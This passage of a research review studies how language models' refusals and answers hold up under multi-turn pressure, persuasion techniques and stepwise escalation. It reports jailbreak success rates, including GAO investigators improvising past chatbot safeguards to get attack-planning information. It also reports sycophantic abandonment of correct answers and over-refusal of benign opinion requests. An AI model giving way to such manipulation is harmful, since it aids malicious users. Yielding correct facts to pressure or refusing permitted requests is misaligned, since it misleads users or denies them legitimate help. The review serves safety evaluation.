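The difference between the two rates may not reflect persistence alone. Many of the single prompts already used tricks such as impersonation or softer wording, and a model that is unusually vulnerable to those tricks could look better in the longer test for that reason alone. The longer attacks also did much more than repeat the request. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists five strategies: role-play, ambiguity, reframing a refusal, splitting a task into parts, and gradual escalation. Average success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30%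 for role-play, but within each strategy the rates varied across models by about 80 points or more.

Conley and Chang used the success labels in Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, which makes independent replication more valuable. This interest is no reason to dismiss the results, particularly as some of them show models improving over several turns.

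### Government and university tests of consumer chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning an attack. They tested two of the chatbots with a scenario about mass casualties and the other two with one about the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced information that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. Investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

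Safeguards responded in every test by declining requests, removing content or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, an article by a consultant (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the investigators began with prepared prompts, which failed on all four chatbots, and then improvised based on the replies. It adds that they planned to stop when they had potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours without it.

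The investigators tested each chatbot once, without a fixed sequence of messages, so their results can't show whether any refusal weakened. They may have weakened a model's refusals through repeated pressure, or they may have tried different approaches until they found one that might also have worked in a new conversation. The distinction hardly matters for GAO's purpose, because a malicious user can do either.

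The tests show that a refusal rate may be a poor guide to a whole conversation. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and found that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still judged the information from the test usable.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian study from May and June of that year, found large differences between consumer chatbots. Roughly one in three multi-turn attacks ended with harmful content. When the researchers put the same request to four chatbots, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, and ChatGPT fell in between. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, which suggests a separate filter rather than a trained refusal. Tests of consumer products measure the protection users encounter, but they often can't separate the effects of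 filters from those of trained refusals.

### When a user declines help

In the cases so far, the user wanted something the model was supposed to withhold. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (October 2026), a simulated user with suicidal thoughts instead turned down the outside help the chatbot recommended. The chatbot's first reply recommended such help in 99.7% of the 2,550 conversations. The user then declined up to ten times, in set phrases such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

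On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 user replies declining it, GPT-5.6 Luna through 8.17 and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In at least half of their conversations, eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the user first declined. The researchers tested two successive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every case. Average persistence fell by about half for the two OpenAI chatbots.

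| Older → newer version | Still recommended help after the user declined ten times | Recommended help again after a change of subject | Replies asking about safety while the user was declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 99% → 89% | 99% → 97% | 2% → 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 66% → 21% | 89% → 55% | 97% → 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | 55% → 26% | 79% → 83% | 97% → 97% |
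| Claude Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 37% → 35% | 97% → 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 59% → 76% | 91% → 100% |

The chatbots recommended help in almost every first reply, so chance can't explain these changes. The changes came from the user's messages, which contained little beyond insistence and a stated preference.

This safety habit disappears under mild pressure, as a refusal might, but it is not a refusal because the user is not asking for anything forbidden. People are entitled to decline a suggestion, and a chatbot that stops repeating it may be respecting their wishes. The researchers say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. The table also shows that a model can drop the recommendation without ignoring the danger. The Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, whereas the Gemini Flash models kept repeating it and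 seldom asked.

The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. They also seldom tried to find out why the user was declining, asking what stood in the way in only 2% of the replies that urged outside help.

Newer versions persisted less here, and Anthropic's were among the least persistent, whereas in Parikh's study newer models held their position more often and Anthropic's gave way least in the replication. A model's firmness in one situation is evidently a poor guide to its firmness in another, so researchers have to test refusals directly to learn whether they last.

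### Which designs can show erosion

Simply insisting rarely reversed a refusal in Parikh's scenes, while in other studies compliance was often higher with new claims, arguments or framings. The studies differ in too many other ways to compare these kinds of pressure fairly, and most of them can't show whether a refusal eroded.

| Kind of pressure | Study | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
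| Fixed pleading and insistence | Parikh | When models give way, but not whether a cold retry would have done the same |
| Urgency, authority and emotion | Sheoran and Hao | A change during the conversation, but not how much of it comes from new claims or wording |
| New arguments, then fiction | Nogueira and colleagues | A change after the first reply, but not which part of the exchange caused it |
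| Mixed attack strategies | Conley and Chang | Success rates under two kinds of attack, with different prompts |
| Adaptive or improvised attacks | Owiredu-Ashley, GAO, Steel and colleagues | Eventual compliance |
| Declining a recommendation | *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* | A clear effect of the conversation, but on a different behavior |

Researchers could learn more from some of these experiments without starting again. For each conversation in which a model gave way, they could send the final request several times in new conversations, along with any facts or framing it relies on. They would also need to replay the original conversation up to that point several times, because some conversations chosen for their success will have succeeded by chance.

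## What models do when a refused request is made smaller or approached in steps

A user may try to avoid a refusal by starting with a small request, or may respond to a refusal by asking for less instead of insisting. Psychologists have studied both approaches in people for at least 50 years. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who have granted a small favor become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the door-in-the-face effect, people who have just turned down a very large favor become more likely to agree to a moderate one. A user trying the door-in-the-face approach might ask for doctor's notes covering a whole month, then for a note covering a single day.

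### The two effects in people

In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some had first refused a request to volunteer at a juvenile detention center for two years. Half of them agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similar rates. A small first request didn't have the same effect as an extreme one, so an earlier request alone was not enough. The replication approached 410 people, compared with 72 in the original, according to Genschow's article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

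The average effect across studies is much smaller. Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting a "yes", and of 0.08 between using it and people doing what was asked. If about half of people agree overall, a correlation of 0.14 means roughly 57% agree with the technique and 43% without it. The foot in the door also has a small effect, which Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) put at 0.17 even under the best conditions.

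In that analysis, both techniques needed a good cause, and the door in the face worked only if the second request followed soon after the first. The door in the face also depends on who makes the second request. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), a field experiment, people turned down a 50-question telephone survey, and then a different organization asked them to answer 30 questions. Only 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier request and 51.9% of those who had first answered eight questions. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the drop from 33.3% could be chance, but it fits Cialdini's explanation that people feel obliged to make a concession when the person asking has made one by asking for less, which a new requester has not done.

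### Retreating to a smaller request

Earlier research on models put the large request and the retreat to a smaller one in a single message, so the model never refused anything. Jordan had nine commercial models reply to the large request before they received the smaller one. The smaller requests were the 60 opinion requests described earlier, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of that request asked for a ranking of every agency, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed.

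Every conversation ended with the same small request, made either on its own or after one of three things: a factual question on the topic, a large request on an unrelated topic, or a larger version of itself. Each model answered each request ten times per condition, and a reply counted as compliance only if two judging models from other companies both labeled it that way.

| Model | Cold | After a factual question | After an unrelated large request | After its own larger version |
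|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
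| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated requests come from a second run, where cold rates differed from those shown by at most about two points.

Retreating from a larger request to a smaller one made four of the five Anthropic models more likely to comply. It made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to, and made no clear difference to the other two models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but on 29 of the 60 requests, making the larger request first made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely.

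Opening with a factual question lowered compliance on every model, so the gains did not come simply from having an earlier exchange. Whether the retreat appears to raise compliance on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on the baseline. All three complied more after the retreat than after a factual question, but less than they did with a cold request.

The unrelated request tests whether refusing anything at all has the same effect. On Opus 5, refusing an unrelated request accounts for a little under half of the gain, and the rest depends on the second request being a smaller version of the first. On all nine models, compliance was higher after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. On several models, however, having just refused something lowered compliance by more than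 the concession raised it.

The gain on Opus 5 needs qualifying because the model refused the larger request outright in only 57.5% of the conversations. In the others it supplied some or all of the ranking and then, as expected after that, gave the single opinion at least 97% of the time. After an outright refusal it gave the opinion 42.3% of the time, 13 points above the cold rate of 29.3%. That difference understates the gain, because the requests whose larger version Opus 5 refused outright were also the ones it seldom answered cold. After accounting for this, Jordan found a gain of 27 or 34 points, depending on how the requests are weighted. These figures are approximate because the model's own behavior determined which conversations they include.

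Opus 5's refusals did erode compared with its response to a cold request, but it gave up only a reluctance to name an advertising agency. Many people would call that over-refusal, and the result is weak evidence about requests that a model has good reason to decline.

### Requests for opinions and requests for usable material

Jordan also tried the retreat on requests from public benchmarks that six of the models had themselves refused. It produced no statistically significant gain on any model. Compliance fell by an estimated 13.3 points on Opus 5, but with only 30 requests, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had refused the larger request, their compliance with the smaller one fell by 16 and 28 points, respectively.

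Jordan attributes the difference to what was requested. Most of the refused benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, but the 60 constructed requests were only for a judgment. When Opus 5 declined to give an opinion, its stated reason was nearly always that it would be guessing, whereas in a sample of 20 benchmark refusals, the objection was always to the requested material itself.

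This would explain why asking for less can succeed in one case and fail in the other. Asking for a single answer labeled as opinion largely removes the objection to an "objectively correct" ranking. A doctor's note for one day is just as false as a set of notes for a month, so the smaller request doesn't address the reason for refusing.

The direct evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. In a test of six models, following a refused request with a smaller one raised compliance by 20.5 points for judgments or explanations and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable material, but the test used only one reply per condition. When Jordan pooled 39 benchmark cases involving judgments or explanations, the gain was only 6.4 points, and the true effect could be zero.

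Changing what the request asks for had a far larger effect than any retreat to a smaller request. Of the 265 requests that Jordan rewrote to ask for an explanation, all but two succeeded on every try. Only about 29 would have succeeded every time if rewriting had made no difference. Jordan didn't test rewordings that still asked for the usable material, so some of the improvement may come from milder wording. No refusal eroded here, because the rewritten requests asked for something else and Jordan sent them in new conversations.

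### First refusals that were partly chance

Jordan needed benchmark requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, because these could move in either direction. The four repeat tries described earlier found few of them, from 9 of 462 requests for GPT-5.6 Sol to 105 of 702 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most first refusals of benign requests were stable by this measure. Under the most permissive way of counting disputed replies, however, the share with mixed results rose to between 22% and 34% for every model.

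Selecting requests in this way inflates their measured compliance rate, because it favors requests that happened to draw compliance by chance. The chosen requests drew compliance on 42.3% of the tries used to select them, but on only 23.1% of fresh cold tries in the experiment itself. If Jordan had used the selection tries as the baseline, compliance would have appeared to drop by 19 points before anyone had applied a persuasion technique.

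### Seven principles of influence

The foot-in-the-door technique has a stronger record on models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of influence that Cialdini, a coauthor, had described in people. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they compared a message that used it with a control message of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of principle, model, substance and message type, for a total of 126,000.

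| Principle | What the message adds | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model has already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favor done for the model | 24% | 31% |

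On average, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. A preliminary study on the older GPT-4o mini had found a rise from 33% to 72%, but part of that study used an easier request, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that newer models resist better.

Commitment, the foot-in-the-door technique, had the largest effect. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, however, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each message. The control results support this warning, since compliance ranged from 19% to 57% even though the control requests all concerned the same six substances. Neutral differences in wording and format therefore mattered about as much as the strongest principle.

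Only the commitment test depends on an earlier exchange. The other six principles change the wording of a request and can be used in a first message, so testing them doesn't show that a refusal weakens during a conversation. The commitment test's control was a request with no earlier exchange, so the test doesn't show whether the similarity of the two requests mattered. Testing that would have required a control conversation in which the model first answered something unrelated.

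Jordan raises further objections to comparing these results with the door-in-the-face experiment. GPT-5 mini graded all the replies, including its own, though human raters agreed reasonably well with its grades. The rates also count partial answers as compliance. The six fixed requests also differed in difficulty between models. Jordan's screening rule requires a model to refuse a request on at least three of four cold tries. Five of the six requests met that rule on GPT-5 mini, but only one did on GPT-5.6 Sol.

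Jordan also argues that the order of the principles varies by model. Commitment raised the rate from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it ranked fifth of seven. The small gain on Haiku 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate could not have risen by more than about 18 points. If the average control rate was 47% and the other two models were at about 33% and 26%, Haiku 4.5 must have started at about 82%.

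### Escalating in steps

Stepwise escalation extends the foot-in-the-door technique over several messages, each asking for a little more than the last. Jordan cites two studies in which such attacks succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average. In the Cisco tests, gradual escalation succeeded 20% of the time and was the least effective of five strategies. The studies used different models and tasks, so escalation has no single success rate.

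A high success rate also doesn't show that the steps mattered, since the last request might have worked on its own. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) tested this in *Automating Deception*. They built 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content, and sent them to seven models. Then they sent each final message without the earlier ones. This comparison is close to the definition of erosion used here, because the final request is worded identically and tried once in each condition.

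| Model | Illegal activities, cold | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, cold | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
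| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the success on illegal activities with GPT-4o mini came from the earlier messages, but with GPT-5 the final message alone would have achieved about two-thirds of it. On offensive content, the earlier messages made GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini less likely to comply, and the differences were statistically significant. A study that reported only the results with the earlier messages included would have credited escalation for successes on offensive content, even though escalation made them less frequent.

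The comparison shows that the conversation history mattered, but not which feature of it, because Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't include a harmless conversation of the same length, unlike Jordan, who used the factual question. They also chose the most effective of several conversation formats they tried, so the size of the effect is that of a tuned attack. The models usually had no reason to refuse the opening messages, so the test is better evidence about preventing a refusal than about reversing one.

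Escalation may be much harder once a model has refused. Jordan cites a study of multilingual attacks in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. Some of that gap must exist because models are more likely to refuse harder requests, both at the start and at the end.

### Human effects and differences between models

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social influence much as people do. The foot in the door fits this description fairly well, because the effect appeared in all three of their models. Jordan found that the door in the face resembled the human effect in one way, in that a smaller version of the same request worked better than an unrelated one. But its overall effect was not humanlike, ranging from a gain of 36.5 points to a loss of 23, while the average effect in people is small and positive.

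A good cause strongly affects how people respond to requests, but it may not affect how models do. Jordan rewrote 88 requests to benefit either other people or the user, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused both versions about equally often (74.8% when others benefited, 76.5% when the user did). The test covered only one model and only requests made without any earlier conversation, so it doesn't show whether a good cause would make retreating to a smaller request more effective.

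Jordan concludes that human influence techniques carry over to models "one model family at a time". The company that made a model doesn't reliably predict how it will react, since Haiku 4.5 reacted to the retreat in the opposite way from Anthropic's larger models. Size and release date don't predict the direction either. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but gained less.

The same model can respond to a stepped approach in opposite ways. Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini complied with a harder request for restricted information twice as often after granting an easier one. Jordan found that compliance in the same version of the model fell from 46.0% to 11.5% after it answered a harmless factual question. The requests differed in kind, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that agreeing to an earlier request is enough by itself to weaken a later refusal.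 The earlier request probably has to resemble the later one, so that the model's own reply becomes a precedent for it.

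## Why models treat insistence as a reason to change their answer

A message such as "Are you sure?" adds no information about the request, yet it can change a model's reply. The usual explanation is that training makes models sycophantic. Most of the evidence concerns factual answers, because researchers can easily tell whether a changed answer is worse than the original.

### How training could reward giving way

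If the people who compare replies for preference training tend to choose those that agree with the user, training makes agreement more likely. A user who objects has signaled that the last reply was unwelcome, so a different reply is more likely to earn a high rating. The model can learn that apologies and reversals score well after signs of displeasure, even if it doesn't understand the user's feelings.

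An early test of this idea came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public collection of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

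Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight of that feature is α, and σ converts the sum to a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues selected replies using the preference model from Claude 2's training, which predicts which replies people would prefer. As they selected more strongly for high scores from this model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The replies were less truthful than those they selected with the same model using a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

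*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, suggests that human preferences are a smaller part of the cause. It examined three collections of preferences and checked whether the user's claims deserved agreement. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from a public website and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

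People may therefore reward agreement mainly for good reasons. But if users in the training data are usually right, a model could still learn to agree with users in general, including those who are wrong. In some of the data, people also directly rewarded agreement with users who were wrong. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, the gap in the public votes was 23.4 points, although it was −2.3 in the five-country collection.

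Automated graders can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a grader whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasized those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions. Well-meant grading instructions can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't establish how often this happens.

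Neither study directly compared ratings for holding firm and giving way after a user objects to a refusal, so the last step of the explanation is a plausible inference. It is less certain for refusals than for facts because developers reward models for declining harmful requests.

### Early tests with "Are you sure?"

Models from 2023 changed their answers under very little pressure. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants factual questions and replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them.

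*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies, and challenged each answer once. The experiment, called FlipFlop, compared five ways of challenging an answer. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17%.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
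|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| The user has a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher said the answer was wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

Open disagreement had a much larger effect than a request for confirmation. Laban and colleagues also conclude that claims of authority are effective, but the table only partly supports this. The linguist's challenge, which included the words "I don't think so. Are you sure?", changed fewer answers than nearly the same words without the PhD, so most of its effect seems to have come from the disagreement.

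The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their switching was not entirely random. But accuracy can still fall if most answers are right to begin with. GPT-4 initially answered about 88 out of every 100 questions correctly. It changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, so out of every 100 questions it abandoned about nine right answers and corrected at most three or four mistakes.

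The experiment used greedy decoding, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes. However, it had no neutral follow-up for comparison, so some changes may have come from having to answer a second time. Laban and colleagues also point out that models changed their answers under pressure whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings. That kind of training can't be the only cause.

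### Confidence and changes of mind

Changing an answer is reasonable if the objection is strong enough compared with the model's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London measured both in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, and read each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. A second message then reported another model's choice and how often that model was right. The second model was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely.

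If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other one, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the first answer is right = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)/*a*

The first answer remains the better choice as long as *p* is greater than *a*. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so their advice should not change the model's answer. Yet with such an adviser, Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, that threshold rose to 92% and 96%, respectively.

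Those thresholds come from tests in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, as it is in an ordinary chat, opposing advice changed 39.2% of the model's answers, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. With a neutral message and a visible answer, the model never changed its answer.

The model gave opposing advice too much weight even when its own answer was visible. Its confidence fell by about 2.0 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, after correcting for the effect of seeing the answer. The ratio was about 2.6 when the answer was hidden, but only about 1.1 for advice that agreed with the model. A model can therefore favor its own answer too much and still overreact to criticism. In a 2026 version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues report that both biases also appear in reasoning tasks.

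This suggests that repeating a refused request may affect a model very differently from objecting to the refusal. The earlier refusal is visible in the transcript and may make the model more likely to refuse again, while criticism has the opposite effect. But the study tested older models and gave them a single piece of advice with a stated accuracy. An insistent user gives no such figure and can keep objecting.

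### How newer models respond

Newer models gave way less in Parikh's scenes, but they can still abandon well-established facts. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the challenges began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, then cited fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first disagreement.

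Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points under sustained pressure. If the changed answers account for the whole fall, simple disagreement caused about 25 to 28 points of it, and all the later pressure caused only 6 or 7.

The answers that were easiest to change had already changed before the fabricated evidence appeared, so this doesn't show that fabricated evidence is weaker than plain disagreement. Testing each kind of challenge in a separate conversation would give a fair comparison. The pattern resembles the one in children, who mostly changed their answers the first time they heard a question repeated.

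Another test of recent models shows why a neutral follow-up is needed. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests whether models change appropriate advice when a caregiver prefers a worse option. In scenarios about older people and children, Muse Spark 1.3 switched least often under this pressure, but it switched more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna after neutral follow-ups.

Models can also be pushed toward agreement without an objection from the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Assistants that remember their users may therefore be more inclined to agree even before a user insists.

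### What carries over from facts to refusals

The same training shapes a model's answers and its refusals, so a learned habit of backing down after criticism could affect both. The experiments on facts also suggest what to measure when testing refusals, especially the effect of the first objection and the difference between doubt and open disagreement. The percentages from those experiments don't apply to refusals, since even warnings and refusals held up very differently in Parikh's scenes.

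Disagreement also means something different after a refusal than after a factual answer. A user who questions a climate fact might know the subject better than the model, and usually gains nothing from a wrong answer. A user who objects to a refusal knows their own purpose better than the model does, but they also want what they asked for, so they have as much reason to object when their purpose is bad as when it is good.

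Confidence is also harder to define for refusals. If a model gives a 90% probability to one of two latitudes, researchers can check whether such answers are right 90% of the time. A 90% probability of refusing only describes how often the model will refuse, not how likely refusing is to be right. Researchers therefore can't repeat the comparison with Bayes' rule without separately judging which refusals are justified.

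### When insistence is evidence

A repeated request can be evidence that the first answer was wrong, so giving way isn't always sycophantic. As in the sticker experiment with children, an objection is informative if people are more likely to make it when the first answer was wrong. A user with a harmless purpose may be surprised by a refusal and ask again, while a user with a harmful one may give up or try another chatbot. If so, insistence is evidence that the purpose is harmless.

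The question is how much more likely. Suppose that 70% of the people who send a certain request have a benign purpose, and that after a refusal 60% of benign users insist, compared with 50% of malicious ones. These figures are invented, but they show the size of the effect:

odds of a benign purpose = 70/30 × 60/50 = 2.8

Odds of 2.8 to 1 are a probability of about 74%, so insistence has raised the figure by only 4 points. If the user instead provides evidence that the model can check, and a benign user is ten times as likely as a malicious one to have it, the odds become 70/30 × 10, or about 23 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

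Matching that evidence would take 13 rounds of insistence if each round counted separately. In practice the rounds don't count separately, because a person who has insisted once is likely to insist again whatever their purpose. Insistence could even count against the user. If 75% of malicious users insisted, the probability of a benign purpose would fall to about 65%.

Whether the reply should change also depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be the benefit of helping a benign user and *H* the harm of helping a malicious one. Helping is worthwhile if the probability of a benign purpose is above

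*H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold for helping is 90%, which the checkable evidence meets but insistence does not. Insistence alone would justify a change only if the threshold were between 70% and 74%. The model should have helped from the start if the threshold is lower than that, and should still refuse if it is higher.

For some requests, such as the one for a false doctor's note, the user's purpose hardly matters, and neither does insistence.

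### Responding to information without giving way to pressure

A model should therefore change its reply when it receives relevant information and keep it under content-free pressure. For any request, this means roughly

P(comply | request, information, insistence) ≈ P(comply | request, information)

To test this, researchers need to measure how a model responds to both pressure and good reasons, because a model that never changes its answer would do perfectly on the first test and one that always gives way would do perfectly on the second.

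Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, used medical questions to measure how often models switch to right answers and to wrong ones. In their stick-or-switch test, they gave 17 models a choice between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If a model correctly chose "none of the above", they offered it another option, either right or wrong, and asked whether it would switch. The table gives the range across three sets of questions.

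| Model | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4–21% | 89–93% |
| GPT-4o | 15–53% | 91–94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39–60% | 86–93% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47–49% | 47–53% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 55–76% | 53–74% |
| Average of all 17 | 36–48% | 66–71% |

Guo and colleagues call it blind switching when a model accepts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. Only a few of the models come close to this, although Guo and colleagues say that most tend toward it. The clearest cases are the three larger Qwen 3 models and some of the smallest models. The average model does distinguish between right and wrong suggestions, but not nearly well enough, since it still accepts more than a third of the wrong ones.

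GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, but it had trouble keeping "none of the above" as its answer through a longer series of wrong suggestions. It chose a right answer and kept it to the end on 76% to 90% of the questions, but did the same with "none of the above" on only 49% to 70%. A refusal is a little like "none of the above" because the model withholds something the user keeps asking for. But these models had no safety reason to decline, and each suggestion added a new possibility, so this is at most a hint about refusals.

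The same two measurements would work for refusals. After each refusal, testers could add a relevant fact in one copy of the conversation and only insist in another. If the fact makes the request acceptable, the model should comply often in the first copy. In the second, it should comply no more often than when it receives the request without any prior conversation.

### Mistaken refusals and claims a model can't check

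Sometimes a model should change its reply even when the user has given no new information. Suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the assistant refuses because the question involves toxic gas. The parent answers, "Seriously?" The assistant should take this as a prompt to reconsider the request, and it should now help because the question was acceptable from the start.

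Reconsidering a refusal is useful only if the model can distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. Suppose 20 of 100 refusals were mistakes. A model that reverses 90% of the mistaken refusals and 5% of the justified ones corrects 18 mistakes and wrongly abandons 4 justified refusals. A model that reverses half of all its refusals corrects only 10 and wrongly abandons 40. The two models may look equally reasonable to a user whose acceptable request was refused and then granted, so tests need to include both acceptable and improper requests.

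Claims that a model can't check are harder to weigh. Someone who says they are a nurse may be telling the truth, but anyone can type the same words. Suppose the probability of a benign purpose again starts at 70%, and that 40% of benign users can truthfully make such a claim while 20% of malicious users make it falsely. The claim then raises the probability to about 82%. If malicious users learn that the claim works and 40% of them start making it, it no longer helps distinguish the two groups, and the probability falls back to 70%.

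Whether the claimed expertise is relevant to the question also matters. *ROUNDS* (2026) can test this because it attributes the same wrong diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. A model that changes its answer equally often in both cases is responding to the disagreement regardless of who disagrees.

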